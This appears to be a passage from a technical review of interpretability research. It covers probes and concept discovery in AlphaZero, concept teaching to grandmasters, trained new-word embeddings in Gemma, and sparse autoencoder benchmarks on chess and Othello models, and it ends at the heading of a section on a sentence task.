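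McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8 rather than a later version so that they could relate their results to the detailed comparisons chess writers had already made between its play and AlphaZero's.

### The probes and their controls

For each concept, layer and checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe. When the concept is a number, such as Stockfish's mobility score, training looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

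$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

Here *z_n* is the layer's activation vector for position *n*, and *c_n* is the value that the concept's program returns for that position. The first term is the average squared error. The second term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the 16,384 activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is σ(*w·z_n* + *b*) instead. The researchers chose λ separately for each probe by checking the probe's predictions on positions outside the training set.

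The positions came from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues trained each numerical probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left about 50,000 training positions for the rarest. Because they used the same human positions throughout, a change in a probe's score must come from a change in the network. However, the test leaves out kinds of position that arise only in AlphaZero's own games.

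The score for a numerical concept is *r*², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. At an *r*² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

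McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere, so the method was not simply fitting arbitrary targets. In the 2022 journal version, they also use the network at training step 0 as a baseline. The baseline is useful because even an untrained layer spreads the 7,616 input numbers over 16,384 activations, which could make a concept easier to predict without any learning. Many concepts scored low both on the raw board and in the untrained network, and their scores rose only with training.

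### Which concepts appeared, and where

Stockfish's total score was one of the more surprising concepts that probes could predict. During AlphaZero's first 16,000 training steps, probes could barely predict it from any layer. From 64,000 steps onwards, *r*² was above 0.75 after ten layers, and the probes' scores stopped improving at about 128,000 steps.

Probe results for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, and AlphaZero's opening play changed in the same period. When White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, Black has twenty legal replies, but human players mostly choose among a handful. The untrained network gave four of these standard replies a combined probability of 20%, the same as random choice. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, that figure rose to 80%. The timing suggests that the probes detected something connected with better play, but it doesn't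 show that any particular concept caused the change.

Scores for check, threats and the possibility of capturing the opponent's queen rose over the first few layers. This fits the way information spreads from square to square, since detecting a capture by a bishop on the other side of the board takes more layers than detecting one by a neighbouring piece. The score for a mate threat kept rising through the later layers. To detect such a threat, the network has to represent what the opponent could do next, so it appears to look at least one move ahead without the search.

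Stockfish's scores for threats, material, and imbalance became easier to predict in the early layers and then harder again. Imbalance compares the types of pieces each side has and, for example, rewards a pair of bishops. Later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the network never computed these scores.

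Some concepts never became predictable. The number of pawns on the same colour as a side's bishop scored low even in its best layer, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among them. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty is the reason, because the board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a probe needs more non-zero weights to track them.

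This penalty can strongly affect the score of an even simpler concept, the difference in material. With a pawn counted as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, the difference is exactly a weighted sum of the input numbers. An unrestricted linear probe on the raw board would therefore predict it perfectly, but the sparse probe did not, and its score rose only with training and depth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network stores the difference in a few activations. By the same reasoning, a low score for another concept may mean only that the network spreads it over many activations.

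Most scores levelled off or fell after about layer 10. The later layers may be choosing moves, or they may be computing things that are not on the list. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers. So even if most concepts on the list scored highly, about half of the network would remain undescribed.

A second training run gave similar results for the list as a whole, but networks that learn similar concepts can still play differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two respected replies to White's third move. Two of four trained networks assigned a probability of about 90% to one reply, and the other two assigned more than 85% to the other reply.

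### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

The probes show whether a layer contains information about a concept, but not how the concept relates to the network's judgement of a position. To study that, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and tried to predict the network's value output, *v*, directly from the concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w\cdot c + b)$$

The vector *c* contains the values of several concepts in one position, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The researchers refitted the weights for each checkpoint to minimise the average absolute difference between the prediction and AlphaZero's output.

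The researchers first used only the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Nobody had given AlphaZero those values, so it seems to have reached estimates similar to those of human players through self-play.

McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled to make their weights comparable. In the journal version, which averages over three training runs, material and space were the first whose weights clearly differed from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000. Imbalance never mattered much, and probes could detect it in early layers but not in the last one, which also suggests that it is not used directly in the final evaluation.

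Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, came to a similar view before seeing these results. He studied games between checkpoints and concluded that the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps but a solid one at 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between the two. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in judging king safety. His assessment is useful support because it comes from the games and does not depend on Stockfish's definitions.

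The regression only describes AlphaZero's outputs. It would give sensible weights for any strong evaluator whose judgements tended to agree with the scores for mobility and king safety, even if the evaluator never computed either one separately.

### Twelve positions with a queen to take

A probe's errors can be more informative than its average score. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, from the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network. In twelve of these positions, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen.

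The likely explanation is a difference in how the two programs search. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen, and White will take Black's queen on the next move. Stockfish's evaluation function can safely count White as a queen down and losing, because Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead in the middle of an exchange and doesn't rely on the score at that point. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to allow for the coming recapture or it will badly misjudge the position.

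McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The errors may instead arise because probes often underestimate extreme values, and a missing queen makes Stockfish's score extreme. But the twelve positions lay close together when the researchers mapped the network's activations, and many other groups of positions with extreme scores contained no large errors. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that they tried, so they had not searched through many probes to find a striking result. A direct test would be to replace Stockfish's score in these positions with its score after the recapture, and see whether the errors disappear.

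As a comparison of two evaluators, these twelve positions show that Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the work between evaluation and search in different ways. The list of concepts helped to expose this difference because one of its concepts didn't fit. Each program's evaluation suits the search that uses it, so neither program is making a mistake. The positions are the probe's worst failures only if Stockfish's score is treated as the correct answer.

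If a probe makes a wrong prediction about a simple factual concept, such as whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file, the probe has probably failed. An error is more likely to reflect a real disagreement when the concept involves judgement and the positions with large errors have something in common.

### What a high or low score leaves open

Because Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard, a low probe score is hardest to interpret for concepts that involve judgement, such as threats. Probes predicted specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, better than Stockfish's overall threats score. So AlphaZero's network seems to compute threats, but it may weight them differently than Stockfish does, or the sparse probe may have missed some of the information.

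There is also no value of *r*² at which a concept counts as present. Even the high score for Stockfish's total could come from a confounder, meaning something else that varies along with it. Two strong chess programs will usually agree about who is winning, so a probe could predict Stockfish's total quite well from AlphaZero's own evaluation, even if the network contained nothing built from the terms Stockfish uses.

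The researchers' largest concern about the list was that it could bias their picture of AlphaZero towards the concepts they had included, so they also decomposed each layer into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. Some patterns were easy to interpret. One in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained, so working without the list was not enough to make the rest of the network understandable.

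### Looking for concepts outside human play

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried to answer this by searching for concepts that human players lack. The search began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

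In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the choice, and that the network represents it as a direction. They looked for a vector *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible that separates the chosen line from a rejected one:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

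The activations after *t* moves are *z_t⁺* in the chosen line and *z_t⁻* in the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. If the purpose of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must also require some positive difference between the lines. Adding more rejected lines, which branch off at different moves, reduces the number of vectors that satisfy all the conditions, so an accidental solution is less likely.

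The same method can recover known concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, fitted vectors to labelled positions and checked whether the inequalities held on new positions. In layer 19, they held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were present, 92% for strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random direction would satisfy about half of the inequalities.

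This earlier version also includes the kind of intervention that McGrath and colleagues lacked. The researchers shifted the network's activations slightly towards the vector for a strategic theme, then gave the network puzzles on that theme. It solved more of them, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best on new positions. At least some of these vectors therefore affect AlphaZero's moves.

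*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart manually identified some features that seemed to track piece safety and rook threats.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

The search produces many vectors, including known concepts and vectors that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if another network could learn from it. For each vector, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which it separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The network they used as the student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities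 on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

A control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on prototypes. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may be that prototypes are better training material for chess in general.

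The novelty filter compares positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, using each set separately. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 17 would survive both stages.

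Schut and colleagues had chosen which layers to search by a similar comparison. In layer 19, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The inputs spanned nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts absent from human games.

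The filter measures what people know only indirectly. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares two collections of positions and does not examine human thinking. It would count an idea as new even if a grandmaster understands it but rarely gets the chance to use it, or avoids it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

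Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world titles. The grandmasters first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, made from the concepts' prototypes. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random. They never gave the concepts names or descriptions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

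| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Each studied different concepts, 13 in all. Results improved on eight of these, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores fell on two concepts, stayed the same on three and rose on eight, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, compared with about seven times using the reported one. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is a good deal weaker than the reported standard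 error suggests.

The larger problem is the lack of a control group. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines before the last stage, so the results can't show whether they learned a particular concept or just learned to expect unusual moves. Schut and colleagues, who describe the study as a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who look for surprising moves anyway. As a control, the researchers could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, much as they had done with the student networks.

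One of the concepts illustrates what the grandmasters were trying to learn. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to attack a knight. Black would chase it away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop would retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then get a better position by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

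In the second puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which normally exposes the king to attack. The grandmaster missed both ideas. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four new ones.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical chances to improve the pieces and restrict the opponent, but they admit that the exact connection between the two puzzles is unclear. When they compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts, the strongest links were with space and recapture. Both puzzles contain surprising chess, but that doesn't show that they illustrate the same idea. The vector may combine several ideas, or it may represent a real one that people haven't yet recognised.

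Another concept, which involved giving up material for space, seems not to have been learnable from a few examples. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a similar puzzle afterwards. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the last stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

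### Whether machine concepts need new words

Hewitt and colleagues use this chess study to argue more broadly that people can't understand AI with the words they already have. They treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication. Chess players can discuss a position quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin", which took generations of play to develop. If AlphaZero's concepts differ from human ones, people will need new words for them too. A good new word should fall somewhere between "thing", which is too general to be informative, and a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, which is too specific to use often.

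To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers created an embedding for each new word, put the word into ordinary prompts, and trained only that embedding to make the model more likely to give one kind of answer than another. The rest of the model did not change, so it behaved exactly as before on prompts without the word.

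The first new word was about length. The prompts asked for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, with the new word in place of "ensure", and training favoured answers that met the limit. In the tests, Gemma never produced an answer of the right length with the ordinary wording, but it did so much more often with the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues tested another new word, meant to produce variety, by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to find the number.

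Both examples teach a human concept to a machine, so they don't show that a person can learn a machine's concept from a new word. A third experiment comes closer. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to mean the kind of answer that scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for extremely "not good" ones. The researchers then looked at what the word produced and explained the machine's concept in ordinary English. When the request was for a recipe, the good answer was effusive and used rich language, and the bad one was a refusal.

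This points to the best objection, which Hewitt and colleagues discuss themselves. People often learn new things without new words, by combining old words into a longer description. A machine's concept might only need a longer description still, such as a paragraph or a book. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions make communication impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not easily form words such as "houseboat".

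The reply is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that new words would be convenient. The original claim was that understanding is impossible without them. The chess study fits the weaker claim better. The grandmasters learned from examples without any new vocabulary, and one explained AlphaZero's plan in ordinary chess terms, pointing out which squares a queen move protected and which pawn advance it prepared.

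Naming a concept would also help little until people could tell when the name applied. Chess players can agree on what counts as a fork because they can check whether one piece attacks two others. For the concept behind the bishop's detour and the pawn advance in front of the king, the only precise test so far is an inequality between activations in AlphaZero's network.

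## Sparse autoencoders tested against board positions

AlphaZero's network receives the location of every piece as part of its input, so it isn't surprising that probes can find the pieces in its layers. In their board-game study, Karvonen and colleagues used language models whose only input is the written record of a game's moves. The moves determine the board exactly, so a program can replay them and label every position without error. The researchers could therefore write their candidate features as code and test them on networks that had to infer the board from the moves.

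The two networks have the same design, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer for each token, or unit of text. ChessGPT learned to predict the next character in 16 million human games, written in standard notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". OthelloGPT learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any line of opposing discs that they enclose. A program generated these games by choosing legal moves at random, so they reflect the rules of Othello but no strategy.

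Karvonen writes in a blog post about the study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, that it is reasonable to assume the networks track the board, though not certain. ChessGPT's moves are legal 99.8% of the time, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Shifting the activations along a probe's directions also changes the predicted moves in the expected way.

### Pieces on squares and strategic properties

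Each property on the lists is a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. Those on the first list test whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties. Othello has two kinds of disc and also 64 squares, which gives 128.

The second list covers chess only. Karvonen and colleagues drew its 14 concepts from their own knowledge of the game and from the AlphaZero study. Twelve describe the whole position, such as whether there is a pin or a fork, or whether the player to move can castle. The other two have an entry for each square, showing whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can move there.

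When scoring how well an SAE could reconstruct the board, the researchers did not count chess pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so a network could guess much of the board just from how far into the text it is. ChessGPT's first layer contains very little information about the board, and an SAE on that layer scored 0.01 under this rule. The same SAE scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included.

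### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the output of the sixth layer. They count latent *i* as firing when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of the largest value it reaches on the data. If φ is the resulting yes-or-no detector and *G* is the list of properties, coverage is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\,\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

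For each property, the inner maximum selects the latent that detects it best. A dictionary scores 1 only if every property has a latent that fires exactly when the property holds.

Board reconstruction lets several latents share the work. On 1,000 training games, the researchers look for every latent that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its high-precision latents fires. They then compare the predicted board *b̂* with the true board *b* at each position *x* in the test set *D*, ignoring empty squares:

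$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\,\max_{t}\,F_1\big(\hat b_t(x);\,b(x)\big)$$

As printed, both formulas allow a different threshold for each term of the sum, but the accompanying descriptions suggest that the researchers tried ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9, and reported the best overall score.

A dictionary can do well on reconstruction and badly on coverage. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 1,000 positions, and a latent fires on 400 of them and on 21 positions without the knight. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.40, so

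$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.40}{0.95 + 0.40} \approx 0.56$$

Now suppose a second latent fires on another 350 positions and a third on another 200, with the same precision. Together the three detect 950 of the 1,000 knights with about 49 false alarms, an F1 of 0.95. Coverage counts only the best of the three. If every property were split among several latents in this way, coverage would be 0.56 and reconstruction about 0.95.

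### Scores for the two games

The table gives the best SAE score on the piece-on-square lists. For comparison, it also gives scores for an SAE trained on a network of the same design with random weights and for linear probes trained with the labels.

| Score | SAE on random network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
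| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random networks' low reconstruction scores show that the SAEs depend on something the networks learned. The size of the chess result is less certain, because an appendix to the study gives different scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining why.

The Othello coverage scores are probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the researchers' code and noticed that it divides by 192 properties, three for each square, although it scores only the 128 that involve a disc. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore score only 0.67. They kept the error so that their scores would be comparable with the earlier ones. If the error also affects the table, the trained network's 0.52 should be 0.78 and the random network's 0.27 should be about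 0.41. A latent that fired on every position would also score about 0.41, since each player owns roughly a quarter of the squares on average over a game.

### The gap to the linear probe

The probe scored 0.98 in chess, so a weighted sum of ChessGPT's activations is enough to locate nearly every piece. The SAEs were given the same activations, but none produced a separate latent for each piece on each square. The best reconstruction score was 0.85, so much of the information was still present in a different form.

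Karvonen's post describes one latent that divides the board differently from the list. When latent 172 is active, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3. When its activation exceeds half of its maximum, there is also a 98% chance that a black bishop is on g4. A reader suggested that the latent might track a particular opening. Karvonen chose the high-precision rule partly because human players remember realistic positions far better than random arrangements, which suggests that they store patterns. An earlier search in OthelloGPT required each latent to have both high precision and high recall, and found detectors for only 33 of 192 square states.

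If ChessGPT also stores patterns, an SAE that described it faithfully would have coverage well below 1. Karvonen's post says nobody knows what the maximum coverage should be. The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 therefore can't be read as the share of the network's knowledge that the SAE missed.

The gap between reconstruction scores of 0.85 and 0.98 is better evidence that the SAEs lose information, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs do not capture everything in the activations. But the gap could also come from their rule for rebuilding the board, which ignores a latent whose precision is 0.94 and cannot combine two weak clues into a strong one, as a probe can. Training a probe on the SAE's copy of the activations would show whether the SAE lost the information or the rule failed to use it.

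At least in Othello, the SAEs were not simply picking up a second copy of the board that the probe had missed. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the fifth layer that classified squares with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, which were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

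### Strategic properties in chess

Results for the second list vary much more. The table compares F1 scores for six of its concepts.

| Property of the position | Linear probe | Best latent, trained network | Best latent, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
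| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE's score of 0.96 for the queen is weak evidence of success, because a latent from a random network does almost as well, as the last column shows. This is probably because players usually have their queens early in the game and lose them later, so the length of the text is a good clue. The score for the ability to give check is lower but has a similar problem, since a latent that fired on every position would reach 0.52 if a check were available in 35% of them.

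The perfect score for being in check is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and a latent only has to detect that the sign has just appeared. En passant is a more convincing case. This special pawn capture is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own pawn, and the notation doesn't mark when it is available. The network has to combine the last move with the location of another pawn to detect it.

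For forks and pins, even the probes score below 0.70. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that ChessGPT does not represent these concepts as directions, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all. Averaging over the list unfairly penalises a dictionary for missing any concept that the network lacks.

### Ranking dictionaries and networks

The two scores were mainly meant to compare ways of training SAEs. Researchers usually compare SAEs by the average number of active latents and by how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces its activations. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on these measures, but the larger ones had higher coverage and reconstruction scores. Karvonen and colleagues expected this from the extra capacity, although having more latents also gives each property more chances of a good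 match.

The scores were also higher for SAEs trained with *p*-annealing, a method the same researchers introduced. An ordinary SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by making latents weaker instead of using fewer of them. With *p*-annealing, the penalty adds up each activation raised to the power *p*, and *p* falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. As *p* approaches 0, every active latent adds about the same amount to the penalty, however strong it is. These SAEs did better on the board scores than gated SAEs, a design that needs 50% more computation each time it runs, although the two were very similar by the usual measures.

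Later scores have been less decisive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. On ChessGPT, its coverage and reconstruction did not differ clearly from those of four other designs, and both fell when more than about 150 latents were active. The paper notes that 150 is large for a network with only 512 activations per layer, and it bases its main analysis on a larger language model. Cao and colleagues did find large differences in Othello, where reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across eight designs with between 184 and 260 active latents each.

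Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, applied the scores to networks without an SAE. They trained several kinds of chess model and treated each unit inside the sixth layer as a candidate feature. An ordinary model had coverage of 0.36 and reconstruction of 0.61. Their own design, which divides the layer into eight smaller networks and uses two at a time, scored 0.43 and 0.84. SoLU, an earlier design proposed for its interpretability, scored lower than the ordinary model on both.

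The new design had about four times as many units to choose from as the ordinary one, so its small lead in coverage is hard to interpret. With the width held constant, replacing the units' activation function with ReLU barely changed coverage (0.424 to 0.418) but raised reconstruction from 0.73 to 0.83. ReLU seems to have produced more high-precision units without improving the best detector for each square.

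### Mine and yours

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". Research on Othello shows how much a preconception about labels can affect results. Singh and colleagues recount that early linear probes, which used the natural labels of black and white for each disc, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Non-linear probes did far better, which suggested that OthelloGPT stored the board in a non-linear form. Other researchers then relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes for these labels were more than 99% accurate.

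The effect on an SAE's score would be just as large. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the player to move owns the disc on C3. Its F1 is 1 for the label "mine on C3", but for "black on C3" its firings are correct only when Black is to move. If turns and colours are evenly balanced, its precision, recall and F1 for "black on C3" are all 0.5. Reconstruction requires a precision of 0.95, so the latent would contribute nothing to the rebuilt board.

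ChessGPT represents pieces in the same relative way. The researchers avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's moves, when "mine" always means white. This makes the labels correct but hides part of what a latent does. One latent fires for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. They suggest it represents an enemy knight on the e-file, one square from the enemy's back row. A researcher who tested it only on White's turns would label it "black knight on e7".

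Researchers discovered the relative coding by trying other labels after the first ones gave poor results. A preconception that only lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.7 would be harder to notice.

### What Othello models represent besides the board

Even with the right labels, a list of occupied squares describes only one moment in the game. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) used SAEs and probes to compare OthelloGPT's layers, and found static attributes such as the board's edges in the early layers and changes to tiles in the deeper ones. Singh and colleagues therefore included the last move and the discs it had turned over in their list, along with the contents of each square. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the list. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 units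 inside layer 5.

Many of these units detect a combination, such as an empty square next to an opposing disc with one's own disc behind it, which is the pattern that makes a move legal. When Singh and colleagues switched off the units matched to one such pattern, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. This happened in 0.8% of cases when a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore affect the moves their descriptions predict, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability by other means.

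A flat list also treats "mine on C3" and "mine on C4" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether OthelloGPT's 192 probe directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square *s* and one vector *f* for each state *c* (mine, yours or empty). It scores each pairing as

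$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

where *B* is a small matrix that the probe computes from the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. A general-purpose compression of the separate probes to the same size reached only 85%.

About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the probe's square vectors were true neighbours on the board, although the probe received no information about which squares are adjacent. The pattern also appeared, but much more weakly, when Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same boards. They do not claim that the network itself represents squares and colours separately, and they point out that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe.

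In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant that flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the moves alone do not always determine the correct board. The network used largely the same directions for both games, and a probe trained on one game could steer predictions in the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

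The network also represented which game it was playing. Part of the fourth layer responded strongly on squares where the two games would differ and hardly at all elsewhere, and the fifth layer passed this signal on. Before any move had revealed the game, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by steering the units involved. A list of which pieces are on which squares doesn't record where the rules differ, although predicting moves well requires that information.

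Cao and colleagues looked for a representation of the rules themselves. They replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. Given one illegal and one legal move, the probe ranked the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94% of the time. They also tested a method that uses no labels. It measures the distance between the activations at one move and the next, which tends to be shorter after an illegal move. This method ranked such pairs correctly 68% of the time using the activations, and 75% using the latents of a gated SAE.

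A network's predictions can depend on more than the board, even when a probe recovers the board accurately. Cao and colleagues cite a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games that predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. A list of board properties would give both positions the same labels.

Researchers made all of these additions to test particular ideas. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead started from the latents and asked how many of them a hand-written list could describe. The network played Othello on a 6×6 board, and its moves remained 99.3% to 99.6% accurate when the sparse latents replaced its own activations. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each latent, using yes-or-no properties of the game. The trees reached an F1 above 0.99 for 35.8% of the SAE's latents in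 the first layer and 6.8% in the last.

To find out why trees failed, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine many trees and can capture more complicated rules. A single tree was enough for more than 70% of the features. Zhang attributes the failures on another 13% to 20% to gaps in the list, even though Othello's rules are short and Zhang wrote the list specifically for this network. Some of these features may be noise, or may depend on quantities that yes-or-no properties capture badly.

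## Sparse autoencoders tested against supervised features for one sentence task

The rules of Othello suggest what a network should keep track of, but English has no comparable rules to base a list on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore studied a single kind of sentence. Researchers had already worked out much of what the network does with it. They also tested their list of concepts on the network before using it to judge any SAE.

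### The task and its three attributes

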